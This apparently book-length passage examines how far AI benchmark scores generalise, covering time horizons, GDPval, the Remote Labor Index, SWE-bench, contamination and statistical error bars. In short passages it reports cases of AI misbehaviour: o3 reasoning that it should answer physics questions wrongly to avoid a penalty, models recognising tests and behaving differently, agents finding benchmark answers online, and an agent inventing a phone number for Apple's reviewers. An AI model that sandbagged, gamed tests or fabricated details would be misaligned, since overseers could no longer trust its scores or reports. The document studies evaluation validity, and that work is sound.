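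Two kinds of judgement task are a small sample, and METR's staff are only one possible panel, but the difference has a plausible explanation. Companies train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and this is much easier when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Checkable answers may therefore be a support factor for the long horizons. If so, a report of a horizon measured on software tasks has to name that domain, just as a report of an effect that holds in Liberia has to name the country.

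### Three hours or fifteen minutes

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how well their models do the companies' own work, which can be compared directly with evaluation scores. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) charts how often coding agents succeeded at tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave them between January and July. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam reads the chart as showing that agents succeeded without human help 80 per cent of the time at tasks of about 15 minutes. By his account, METR's 80 per cent horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was about three hours, or 12 times as long.

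Two time horizons should be compared as a ratio only if they use the same success rate. Sol's 11.3 hours is about 45 times the 15 minutes, but the first figure is for 50 per cent success and the second is for 80 per cent, so part of the ratio comes from the lower standard. Under the constant-risk formula, Sol's 80 per cent horizon would be about 3.6 hours, and the ratio about 15.

A 12-fold gap at equal success rates is still large, and several differences between the two sources could contribute to it. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success, left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and estimated how long a person would take instead of timing anyone. A researcher stepping in to help also doesn't show that the agent would have failed alone. Real research is messier than a test suite. The two sources also measure human time differently. Naam explains in *The Most Important Charts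 in AI are Wrong*, written in November, that METR's task lengths reflect a generally skilled programmer, and that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. At that speed, a three-hour task would take 18 minutes, so this difference alone could account for most of the gap.

Naam's later figures, again at 80 per cent success, are an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine minutes for Google. He calculates that benchmark horizons are now 33 and 41 times as long. These benchmark horizons are extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number, rather than measured by METR. The rule for converting the index into hours comes from earlier models. The 12-fold gap compares older models but involves one fewer assumption.

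The comparison can also be made at 50 per cent. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that, by OpenAI's figures for October, agents completed 46 per cent of tasks estimated at two to four hours without intervention, and 35 per cent of those estimated at four to eight hours. That suggests a 50 per cent horizon of roughly two hours, compared with METR's 11.3 hours for Sol. The ratio is nearly six, though Sol's confidence interval allows a ratio anywhere from 2.5 to 20, and by October the researchers had newer models than Sol.

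OpenAI's two horizons also test the explanation behind the measure. If the risk of failure per minute is constant and the 50 per cent horizon is two hours, agents should succeed at 80 per cent of tasks that take nearly 40 minutes. Naam's figure is 16 minutes, even after an adjustment in the agents' favour. Agents therefore fail at short research tasks more often than length alone would predict, so something else about the tasks must be stopping them, possibly the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing software for running finished models. Some of that difference may still come from length, since one kind of task may take longer than the other.

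Success rates also help to explain how OpenAI could announce, in the same publication as the chart, that it had built an automated "research intern" able to do tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI meant tasks the system can carry out under human direction, and more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one intervention. A system can sometimes complete long tasks with help and still be reliable only on tasks that take minutes, so a reader who hears only "days" or only "15 minutes" will expect quite different things from the same agents.

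### Whether a crude model can still predict a trend

A defender of the time horizon can concede all this and reply that it was never meant to predict success on a particular task. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, itself a critical article, quotes the forecasting group AI Futures Project calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Suppose that the horizon on real work is always the benchmark horizon divided by some constant *k*. Then both double at the same rate, and the real one merely lags behind:

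delay = log₂ *k* × doubling time

If *k* = 12 and the doubling time is four months, as Newsroom America reports, the delay is about 14 months. Naam accepts the arithmetic and notes that even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. A forecast can therefore be wrong by little more than a year even if the level it starts from is wrong by a factor of 12, just as an unrepresentative sample can give the right effect.

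The reply works only if *k* is constant. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts and extrapolated benchmarks implied. The figures for longer tasks are more favourable to the defender. In March, OpenAI's agents completed 23 per cent of tasks of two to four hours on their own. By October they completed 35 per cent of tasks twice as long. The length at which they succeed about a quarter of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months. These figures are consistent with the 3.4-fold increase that a doubling every four months would produce, but do not confirm it. Agents' occasional success on long tasks may be improving faster than their reliability on short ones, in which case there is no single *k*.

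Both trends also depend on which tasks the researchers gave the agents. OpenAI reports that the mix has been shifting towards longer and higher-level work. If researchers learn what agents are good at and delegate accordingly, success rates will rise without any change in the models. If they delegate harder tasks instead, the rates will understate the models' improvement. METR's fixed set of tasks avoids this problem, which is a good reason to keep using it to measure trends.

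Even a stable trend in hours does not establish a stable trend in ability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal intervals as degrees Celsius do, so an extra unit may not always represent the same improvement. Going from one-hour to two-hour tasks might take a small advance and going from two to four hours a large one, or the reverse. A forecast that the horizon will double by a certain month therefore does not justify the claim that models will be twice as capable.

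The forecast is most reliable for the kind of task that produced the trend. If reinforcement learning on checkable problems is driving the growth, horizons on software tasks could keep doubling while the ability to choose a good research question improves slowly, and the constant that links the two would grow with each new model. To find out, researchers need to measure performance on judgement tasks repeatedly, which METR has only begun to do.

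## Whether AI test tasks match real tasks and conditions

A time horizon measured on software tasks is a doubtful guide to other work, partly because the test's designers chose those tasks and left others out. Scope plausibility is the standard for judging that choice. For an AI test, a reader has to ask which population of tasks the designers had in mind, how they drew tasks from it, and whether the test's scoring, environment and date resemble the conditions in which people will use the model.

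### Two tests with a sampling frame

Few benchmarks start from a list of the work they are meant to represent. *GDPval*, which OpenAI built to test models on professional work, is an exception. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of American GDP. Within each sector, they chose the occupations with the largest total wages, provided that at least 60 per cent of their tasks were digital, which gave 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on work they had done.

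The Remote Labor Index comes from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, and removed those that did not suit a standard test. They advertised in the remaining 43 and paid freelancers an average of 41 dollars for a past project. After several rounds of checking, they had 240 projects covering 23 of the 64 categories.

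| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | Highest-paying digital occupations in nine sectors | Categories of freelance work on Upwork |
| Left out | Physical work, proprietary software, personal data, communication with other people | Physical work, contact with clients, teamwork, back-end programming |
| Median time for a professional | 5 hours (public subset) | 11.5 hours |
| Scoring | Experts compare the model's work with a professional's, without labels | Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the work |
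| GPT-5's score in 2025 | 39.0% | 1.7% |

Both frames determine which kinds of work are eligible, but not which tasks within them enter the test. GDPval's professionals picked examples from their own careers rather than drawing them at random from a record of their weekly work. Experts gave the tasks an average rating of 4.4 out of 5 for representativeness, but they rated only submitted tasks, so the ratings can't show whether some kinds of task are missing. The 220 tasks behind the main results cover 208, or about 14 per cent, of the 1,470 tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues counted in the American government's database of occupations.

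The freelancers' projects have a similar weakness. Freelancers could supply only work they were willing and free to sell, which probably excluded confidential projects. Mazeika and colleagues show that their projects take about as long as jobs in a random sample from Upwork. But length is only one characteristic, and two jobs that each take a person ten hours may differ greatly in difficulty for a model.

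The overall effect of the exclusions is also unclear. Models are relatively good at programming, so leaving out back-end work probably lowers Remote Labor Index scores, while leaving out projects that require talking to a client probably raises them. These effects could cancel out, but nobody has measured either.

GPT-5's two scores show how much the choice of frame and scoring can matter. It succeeded two times in five on one test of economically valuable remote work and one time in sixty on another, the Remote Labor Index. A reader given only that description of the tests could not have predicted either score. The projects in the Remote Labor Index are longer, and many involve video, architecture or three-dimensional design. Its scoring rule is also stricter in one respect, because a client can refuse two imperfect documents, whereas an expert comparing them may still prefer one. The harnesses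 also differed, so the gap cannot be attributed to any one of these causes.

When GDPval launched in 2025, experts rated 47.6 per cent of the work by Claude Opus 4.1, the best-scoring model, as at least as good as a professional's. That result describes the models of a year ago, but the Remote Labor Index has newer figures. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.5 per cent for the best agent at launch. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, dates the update to July 2026 and gives 16.1 per cent, as does The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The difference is less than one project in 240. More importantly, the new models also had stronger harnesses, so the rise is not due to the models alone.

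In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on such benchmarks to be accompanied by real usefulness, but they consider the tasks too self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could take over whole digital professions. Mazeika and colleagues also accept that an agent scoring 100 per cent might still do worse than people at the kinds of work they excluded from their test.

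SWE-bench, a widely used programming benchmark, consists of problems from the public records of 12 popular open-source projects written in Python. Its designers could use these problems because each came with a fix and tests that the fix passed. This is a sensible way to collect thousands of realistic problems with little effort, but it produces a convenience sample. The projects weren't chosen to represent a defined population of programming work, so a firm with private code in another language can't tell from the design how much its own work differs from the sample.

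### Outcomes: passing the tests and being useful

Researchers have examined SWE-bench's scoring rule more closely than its sampling. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that people had already screened for quality. The auditors looked at 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent had flawed tests that reject correct solutions.

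The 59.4 per cent applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI chose as most likely to be flawed. That is about 82 flawed problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500. Some of the other 362 could also be flawed.

METR examined the opposite error by asking maintainers of open-source projects whether they would accept code that had passed SWE-bench's tests. They would not merge about half of it, according to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Code can pass every test and still be hard to read, ignore the project's conventions or break something that the tests do not cover.

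These results are compatible, because each study looked at one side of the pass mark. OpenAI's auditors studied problems that models failed, where they would mostly find tests that were too strict. METR studied solutions that passed, where it would mostly find tests that were too lenient. To combine them for a particular model, we need both rates:

share worth merging = pass rate × share of passes worth merging + failure rate × share of failures worth merging

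Suppose a model passes 70 per cent of problems, half of those solutions are worth merging, and a fifth of its failures are good code that a flawed test rejected. The share worth merging is then 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.41, so the benchmark score has a variable selection bias of 29 percentage points. With stricter tests and a more careful model, the bias could be negative, so the score would understate the share worth merging.

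Whether a firm should use the 41 per cent figure depends on how its programmers work. The model gets one attempt on a benchmark, but a programmer can usually revise code that a colleague rejects. If most objections are about style, a second attempt may fix them, and 70 per cent could be more accurate for reviewed code. For code that nobody reviews, 41 per cent is safer.

### Units: tidy tasks and messy ones

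Benchmark tasks tend to be clear and self-contained so that a computer can mark them. In its original work on time horizons, METR rated its tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as whether a mistake is hard to undo or the surroundings change while the agent works. Models did worse on messier tasks than their length would predict. But models improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks, which supports using the benchmark to measure trends even if it overstates how well models do on real tasks.

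That reassurance is limited because no task scored above 8 out of 16 for messiness, and METR estimated that writing a good research paper would score at least 9. In Egami and Hartman's terms, messiness changes from a population problem to a context problem above 8, so extending the line to 12 assumes that the pattern continues where there are no data.

Ratings of this kind also can't show whether messiness causes the failures, because messy tasks may be harder in other ways. Patwardhan and colleagues tested this more directly by rewriting GDPval's prompts to leave out details such as where to find a figure in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. The new prompts were on average 42 per cent as long as the originals. GPT-5 did worse on them, and struggled in particular to work out the missing context. The underlying jobs were the same, so the vaguer instructions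 probably caused the drop.

GDPval's reviewers judged 89 per cent of its tasks well specified, meaning that the instructions were about as clear as those in real work. This is a point in the benchmark's favour. But professionals seldom receive everything in one message. They may spend a week in meetings before anyone can write such clear instructions, and GDPval doesn't test that part of the job.

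### Settings: an undefended network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated computer networks for them to attack. One imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to capture. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and lacked defensive tools that many real networks have, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI therefore said it could not tell whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

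An invented example shows why this limit is serious. Suppose a model always completes all 32 steps when nobody is watching. On a defended network, each step has a 5 per cent chance of alerting someone who then shuts the model out. The model's chance of finishing is 0.95³², or about 19 per cent. If the chance of an alert is 10 per cent at each step, it falls to about 3 per cent. A model that scores 100 per cent on the undefended network could therefore have either of these success rates on a defended one, or still succeed every time if nobody reads the alerts.

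AISI would need to vary the defences to choose between them. Building 50 more undefended networks would not help, just as polling more voters in a safe district would not show how people vote in a competitive one. The model might also behave differently if it had a reason to avoid detection, so subtracting a fixed penalty for detection could understate what it can do.

Test conditions also include the agent's budget, which is the number of tokens (pieces of text) it may process. Kirgis and colleagues cite evidence that agents' performance on cyberattacks keeps rising with the logarithm of this budget, so each tenfold increase brings roughly the same improvement. A small budget can therefore make a test understate the danger from a well-funded attacker, even while the absence of defenders makes the test overstate it.

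### Time: questions that models have already seen

A benchmark can become less reliable after its questions are published, because they can enter the data that companies use to train later models. This is known as contamination, and it means the score partly reflects memorisation. OpenAI's audit found that leading models had been trained on some of the SWE-bench Verified problems.

Contamination can also happen during the test. Kirgis and colleagues list agents that found the answers to hacking exercises on blogs, and others that browsed to the benchmark's own dataset online. The score can then be too high even if the questions were new to the model.

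Keeping the questions secret helps with both problems. Mazeika and colleagues hold back 230 of their 240 projects and block websites where some of the finished work appears. OpenAI published the prompts and files for GDPval's 220-task subset, so other researchers can check and reuse it, but a later model's score on those tasks is harder to interpret. The American National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is also keeping test data secret in a new programme that tests models on data they have not seen, beginning with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

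A lower score on new questions does not prove that the old ones leaked. By 2019, for example, researchers had been comparing their models on the same ImageNet test photographs for years, and many suspected that the models had become fitted to those images. Recht and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs.

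But the ranking of the models barely changed, and the models that scored highest on the old photographs tended to lose least. If years of tuning to the old test had produced the gains, the most heavily tuned models should have lost most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were probably slightly harder. Small differences in how people had selected the images were enough to move the scores by more than ten points, and those differences were difficult to see in advance.

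An evaluator can separate contamination from a difference in difficulty by also testing a model trained before the old questions were published. Suppose the older model scores 60 per cent on the old questions and 55 per cent on new ones, while a recent model scores 85 and 65. Neither set can have been in the older model's training data, so its 5-point drop suggests that the new questions are harder. The recent model drops 20 points, and the other 15 might be due to contamination. This assumes that the extra difficulty would lower both models' scores by about the same amount, which is more plausible when their abilities are close.

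### When a model recognises a test

The remedies so far improve the tasks, but they rely on the model behaving the same way whether or not it is being tested. A model that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave differently in each, in which case the treatment interacts with the setting.

Suppose models A and B both follow a company's safety rules in 95 per cent of tests. In ordinary use, A still follows them 95 per cent of the time, but B does so only 80 per cent of the time, because it behaves better when it recognises an evaluation. If an evaluator gave both models a random sample of real requests in her test environment, she would still get 95 per cent for each. Random sampling makes the test tasks representative of real ones, but the models still perform them under test conditions. Adding more tasks would not show how the models behave outside a test.

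Models can often tell tests from real use. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given a random transcript from each group, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The figure for people was 92 per cent. Both models and people did better on transcripts of agents at work than on chats.

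This is evidence that models now more than a year old could recognise a test when asked. It does not show that a model wonders about this unprompted or acts on the answer, but there are examples of models doing so. Kirgis and colleagues quote written reasoning in which o3, an OpenAI model, concluded that doing too well on physics questions would bring a penalty and that it should answer some wrongly. In another case, it considered underperforming and then answered honestly. Recognising a test can therefore lower a score as well as raise it, and a reader could not tell which had happened from the final answer alone.

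To estimate how much signs of a test affect a model's behaviour, an evaluator has to vary them, for example by giving the model the same tasks with and without placeholder names or an implausibly tidy set of files. If the model's behaviour doesn't change, that is somewhat reassuring, though it may be relying on signs she did not think to remove. Records of ordinary use would be better evidence about common behaviour, but they help less with rare and dangerous behaviour, which evaluators want to find before anyone is using the model.

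### Errors in both directions

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmark scores can be too low as easily as too high, though critics usually complain that they are too high. Companies can train on any task precise enough for a benchmark, which inflates scores. But an agent may fail because it runs out of budget or meets a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated visitors, and these failures are weak evidence about its skill at the task.

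Finding such errors requires reading the logs, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. Kirgis and colleagues did this for the airline part of τ-bench, in which an agent handles simulated customers. They measured how often agents succeeded in all five attempts at a task. The benchmark had understated this figure by nearly 50 per cent for leading agents because of mistakes and ambiguities in its tasks. Their survey of earlier cases includes a scoring bug that lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by 16 per cent on one set of tasks, and an overly strict marking rule that lowered Claude Opus 4.5's by 17 per cent on another. It also includes agents that looked up a later version of a project's code, which already contained the fix.

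A demanding measure, such as five successes in five attempts, is especially sensitive to faulty tasks. An agent with an independent 90 per cent chance of success on each attempt will succeed all five times on 59 per cent (0.9⁵) of sound tasks. If a fifth of the tasks have a wrong answer key, its score drops to 47 per cent, and even a perfect agent would score only 80 per cent.

Whether an obstacle in a test counts as an error depends on what the evaluator wants to infer. Kirgis and colleagues make this point about token limits. A limit that cuts an agent off distorts a measurement of how well it can attack computers in general, but the limit is part of what the evaluator is measuring if the claim is about that agent with that budget. The evaluator then still needs to know whether users will have the same budget. Similarly, someone who wants to know whether an agent could fill in a form should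 remove CAPTCHAs from the test, while a firm that plans to use the agent on real websites should leave them in.

### A few long tasks as chosen cases

Kapoor and colleagues propose supplementing benchmarks with "open-world evaluations", which use a few long, messy tasks in real settings. People may step in when the agent meets an irrelevant obstacle, and researchers study the logs instead of computing an average. In their first example, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it published in Apple's App Store. It succeeded, but needed one avoidable intervention after it forgot where it had stored some credentials. It also invented a telephone number for Apple's reviewers. The run cost about $1,000. Only $25 was spent on developing the app, and nearly all the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had approved it.

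One app is too small a sample to estimate a success rate. It might still support a wider claim as a least-likely case, but that requires ranking tasks by how hard they are for the model, and no dependable ranking exists across different kinds of work. Claude agents have built a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run) that could compile the core of the Linux operating system, which would take a skilled person a long time to build. Yet agents attempting the freelance projects produced floor plans that did not match the client's sketch. According to evidence reviewed by Kapoor and colleagues, the tasks agents can manage are 10 to 100 times shorter for visual work on a computer than for text.

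The ranking is more believable within one kind of work. Success with the compiler is a good reason to expect success with smaller programs that have equally thorough tests. Success with the app supports less, because the app was deliberately simple, which made the programming closer to a most-likely case. It did show that the forms, signatures and review process around an app are not enough to stop an agent. If the agent had failed there even with help, that would have been strong evidence against claims that agents could flood the store with apps.

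Selective reporting weakens this kind of evidence further. If ten groups each attempt a task at which agents succeed one time in ten, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one group will have a success to report. Kapoor and colleagues note that the accounts often come only from the experimenters, with little independent checking. They recommend stating beforehand what the task is supposed to measure, recording every intervention and releasing the logs. They claim only that a single success can give early warning of what agents may soon do routinely. One well-documented case is enough for that purpose, because a government can start preparing for automated spam once it knows that such spam is possible, even if it does not yet know how often it works.

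### Declaring the target

Much of the difficulty in interpreting a score comes from not knowing what it was meant to cover. NIST began work on guidance about this with a draft, AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests of language models. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (NIST, 2026) invited comments on the draft until 31 March. According to Smith's summary of the draft in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026), evaluators should state how they intend to use the results, what capability they are measuring, and whether the benchmark measures it directly or is only a proxy. They should also avoid claims that go beyond the benchmark's scope.

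The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, has since built on the draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It asks evaluators to state what they have excluded and to make test conditions as close to real use as is practical. It also recognises that matching real use can conflict with comparing models fairly. All models' answers should be scored the same way, but a prompt that suits one model may make another look worse than it is, so how far to standardise prompts depends on the purpose of the test.

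The score an agent needs can depend on its intended use. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton University researchers point out that an agent with 90 per cent accuracy may be suitable for helping a person who checks its work but inadequate for working alone. They also want evaluators to repeat each task, because an agent that always fails the same tenth of tasks is easier to manage than one whose failures vary unpredictably.

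Evaluation Cards record such information in a common format. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) derived the format from a review of 52 papers and from interviews with people who produce or use evaluations. The format has fields for a test's goals, the concept and context it covers, the evidence for its validity, and precautions against contamination and models recognising the test. It also records the exact set of questions, subset and scoring rule behind a score, which a claim such as "GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH" leaves vague.

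Current reports fall far short of this. When Reuel and colleagues applied the format to about 100,000 published results for 635 benchmarks, the median benchmark had 10.7 per cent of the relevant documentation. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5 per cent lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. For 98.2 per cent of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one organisation had reported a result. Where several had, their scores differed by more than the 5 per cent threshold in about half of the groups. These figures depend partly on what software could extract from public sources, so some of the missing details may exist elsewhere.

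Critics can test a stated target, although filling in a card does not make a sample representative, and both the card and the NIST draft are voluntary. For the Remote Labor Index, an adequate statement might read: "In July 2026, the best agent tested, using a strong harness, produced work that a reasonable client would accept for about 16 per cent of a set of self-contained freelance projects. The projects came from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, and none required contact with the client." A design studio whose projects involve client meetings and changes to the brief could see that the sample does not include work like its own.

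## Estimating AI performance beyond the questions tested

A statement like the one for the Remote Labor Index describes what a score covers, but not how far the score might be from the true value, which depends on which quantity readers want to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, February 2026), by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is a model's expected success rate on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark. Generalised accuracy is its expected success rate over the wider population of questions similar to those in the benchmark.

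The average score can estimate either kind of accuracy, but the margin of error differs. Specification credibility requires the method to support the claim, and a margin calculated for one kind of accuracy does not support a claim about the other.

### One score, two margins of error

A language model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next, so even its score on a fixed test depends partly on luck. An estimate of how it would perform on similar questions is more uncertain, because it also depends on which questions happened to be on the test.

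Suppose that a test has *n* questions and the model tries each one *k* times. Let *B* be the between-question variance, which measures how much the model's chance of success differs from question to question. Let *W* be the within-question variance, which measures how much its answers to the same question vary, averaged over the questions. Then:

variance of the estimate of benchmark accuracy = *W*/(*nk*)

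variance of the estimate of generalised accuracy = *B*/*n* + *W*/(*nk*)

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the formula for generalised accuracy by treating the questions as random draws from a larger population. The formula for benchmark accuracy treats the questions as fixed, so it has no term for differences between them.

Take a test of 200 questions with 10 trials each, on which a model scores 70 per cent. Let *B* be 0.10 and *W* be 0.11. The standard errors, which are the square roots of the variances, are

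benchmark accuracy: √(0.11/2,000) = 0.007, or 0.7 percentage points

generalised accuracy: √(0.10/200 + 0.11/2,000) = 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points

The 95 per cent confidence intervals are therefore about 68.5 to 71.5 per cent for benchmark accuracy, which covers only these 200 questions, and 65.4 to 74.6 per cent for generalised accuracy, which covers the wider population of questions they came from. An analyst who treated all 2,000 answers as independent would get a standard error of 1.0 percentage points, which is too large for benchmark accuracy and much too small for generalised accuracy.

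More trials per question would soon stop helping. Even with unlimited trials, the standard error for generalised accuracy would be 2.2 points, because the test would contain the same 200 questions. If the evaluator instead collected her 2,000 answers from 2,000 different questions, the standard error would fall to 1.0 points.

That calculation assumes each question was drawn independently. But many reading tests include several questions about the same passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error on DROP, a benchmark with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages.

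### A lead that may not last

Suppose a rival model with the same variances scores 73 per cent. On the fixed test, the standard error of its 3-point lead is about 1.0 point, so the lead is very unlikely to be luck. If we treat the two scores as unrelated, the standard error of the lead over the wider universe of questions is 3.3 points, and the lead could easily be zero.

But the scores are related, because both models answered the same questions. Miller recommends subtracting one model's result from the other's on each question and analysing the differences, which removes the luck that the two models share. If *ρ* is the correlation between their chances of success across questions, then

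variance of the lead over the wider universe = 2*B*(1 − *ρ*)/*n* + 2*W*/(*nk*)

With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 2.5 points and the interval for the lead runs from about −2 to 8. The rival is better on this test, but this doesn't show that it would be better on another test of the same kind. With a correlation of 0.9, the standard error is 1.4 points and the interval just excludes zero. So whether a lead generalises depends partly on how much the models tend to get the same questions wrong, which a reader can't work out from the two scores.

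NIST's *New Report*, which summarises AI 800-3, notes that some pairs of models in NIST's data differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. It adds that the usual shortcut, dividing the standard deviation of the results by √*n*, gives a valid interval for generalised accuracy but one that is too wide for benchmark accuracy.

Benchmark accuracy is the right measure for some purposes. A company that runs the same 200 questions on every new version of its model may only want to know whether an update broke something. A firm choosing a model for its own work cares about those questions only as a guide to how the model will do on others, so it needs at least the wider interval.

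### How a mixed model works

Keller and colleagues also recommend a method that other sciences use widely but AI evaluators seldom do, the generalised linear mixed model. It analyses the answers of many AI models together. A simple version has five steps:

1. Record every answer as right or wrong, along with which AI model gave it and to which question.
2. Express each chance of success as odds. A chance of 80 per cent is odds of 4 to 1. The method uses the logarithm of the odds, which has no upper or lower limit, so its predictions always stay between 0 and 100 per cent.
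3. Assume that these log-odds are the sum of two numbers, one for the AI model's ability and one for how easy the question is.
4. Treat the easiness of the questions as random draws from a bell curve, and estimate the abilities and the width of the curve from the data. The model is "mixed" because it combines fixed quantities (the abilities) with random ones (the questions).
5. To get generalised accuracy, calculate an AI model's chance of success at every point on the curve and take the average.

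The last step matters because a model's average success rate differs from its success rate on an average question. Suppose model A's odds of success on an average question are 4 to 1 and model B's are 1.5 to 1. To keep the arithmetic short, we can replace the bell curve with two equally common kinds of question, easier ones that multiply the odds by six and harder ones that divide them by six.

| | Middling question | Easier questions | Harder questions | Average of easier and harder |
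|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 96% | 40% | 68% |
| Model B | 60% | 90% | 20% | 55% |

The simple version also makes the strong assumption that each question has the same easiness for every model, which is why A beats B on every question in the table. It therefore cannot represent a pair of models where one is better at easy tasks and the other at hard ones, as in the earlier example of programming tasks. An analyst can add a term for each combination of model and question, but estimating these terms requires more data.

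The method also assumes that the bell curve is about the right shape and that the questions are independent draws. NIST acknowledges that the method needs more assumptions than simple averaging, but notes that analysts can check some of them. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, cites simulations of a closely related method in which estimates became unstable when the AI models were few, clustered or not normally distributed. This could be a problem because the leading models come from a few companies and often resemble one another.

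### What NIST found

Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. Mixed models and averaging gave similar estimates of generalised accuracy, but the mixed models' intervals were narrower. This extra precision comes from the mixed models' assumptions rather than from additional questions, so it is useful when those assumptions hold.

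Another benefit was an estimate of each question's difficulty. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were harder for the models than physics or biology questions. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. The questions that are hard for people may differ from those that are hard for models, or the writers may have misjudged the difficulty even for people.

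The method can also separate the variance between questions from the variance between a model's repeated answers to the same question. The models averaged roughly 83 per cent on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, one with word problems about small tables and the other with logical arguments to judge as valid or invalid. Results varied more between questions on the tables, and more between repeated answers on the arguments.

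An evaluator can use this difference to decide whether to spend her budget on more questions or on more trials per question. Suppose, with invented figures, that *B* is 0.12 and *W* is 0.02 for the tables, while *B* is 0.04 and *W* is 0.10 for the arguments. With 100 questions, going from one trial per question to ten lowers the standard error for generalised accuracy from 3.7 to 3.5 points on the tables and from 3.7 to 2.2 on the arguments. For the tables, she should write more questions instead.

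### When there are only a few tasks

A single attempt at a long agent task can cost hundreds of dollars, so evaluators may have fewer than 20 results. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a Bayesian version of the mixed model that the UK AI Security Institute developed for this situation. The analyst begins with a prior, which is a statement of how plausible different values are before the test, and updates it with the results.

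The method gets more from small samples by partial pooling, which means moving the estimate for each group of tasks towards the average of all groups. It moves an estimate further when the group has fewer results. Suppose that a model succeeds at 3 of 4 cybersecurity tasks, but its average across all kinds of task is 40 per cent. The raw figure of 75 per cent is probably too high, because four tasks are so few. If success rates typically differ between kinds of task by about 15 points, an approximate calculation gives

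weight on the raw figure = 0.0225 ÷ (0.0225 + 0.24/4) = 0.27

where 0.0225 is the variance between kinds of task (0.15²) and 0.24 is the variance of a single result (0.4 × 0.6). The pooled estimate is 0.40 + 0.27 × 0.35, or about 50 per cent. With 30 successes in 40 tasks, the weight would be 0.79 and the estimate 68 per cent.

In one demonstration by Luettgau and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, solved about 47 per cent of 1,257 coding questions and about 84 per cent of 6,768 reasoning questions. Averaging all the answers gives about 78 per cent, because most of the questions were about reasoning. HiBayES estimated overall performance to be midway between the two scores, with a much wider interval.

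The wider interval represents the uncertainty better, but the midpoint is no more objective than the average. It gives coding and reasoning equal weight, whereas a firm that used the model for coding nine times out of ten should expect about 51 per cent. Two subjects are also too few to show much about how performance varies between subjects in general, so the prior strongly affects the interval. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that hierarchical estimates let evaluators generalise more confidently to real-world use, but this is true only if real use resembles another draw from the same collection of subjects.

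They treat two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule is also risky with small samples, because a model tested on five tasks will have an interval wide enough to contain those of many better and worse models.

### Splitting the variance by source

A different harness, as well as different questions, might have changed the result. Lee Cronbach, whose letters for units and settings M-STOUT draws on, developed a general treatment of this problem with three colleagues. They called it generalisability theory and described it in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (Cronbach, Gleser and colleagues, 1972). Researchers can use it to estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from each feature of the test, and so decide which feature to sample more widely.

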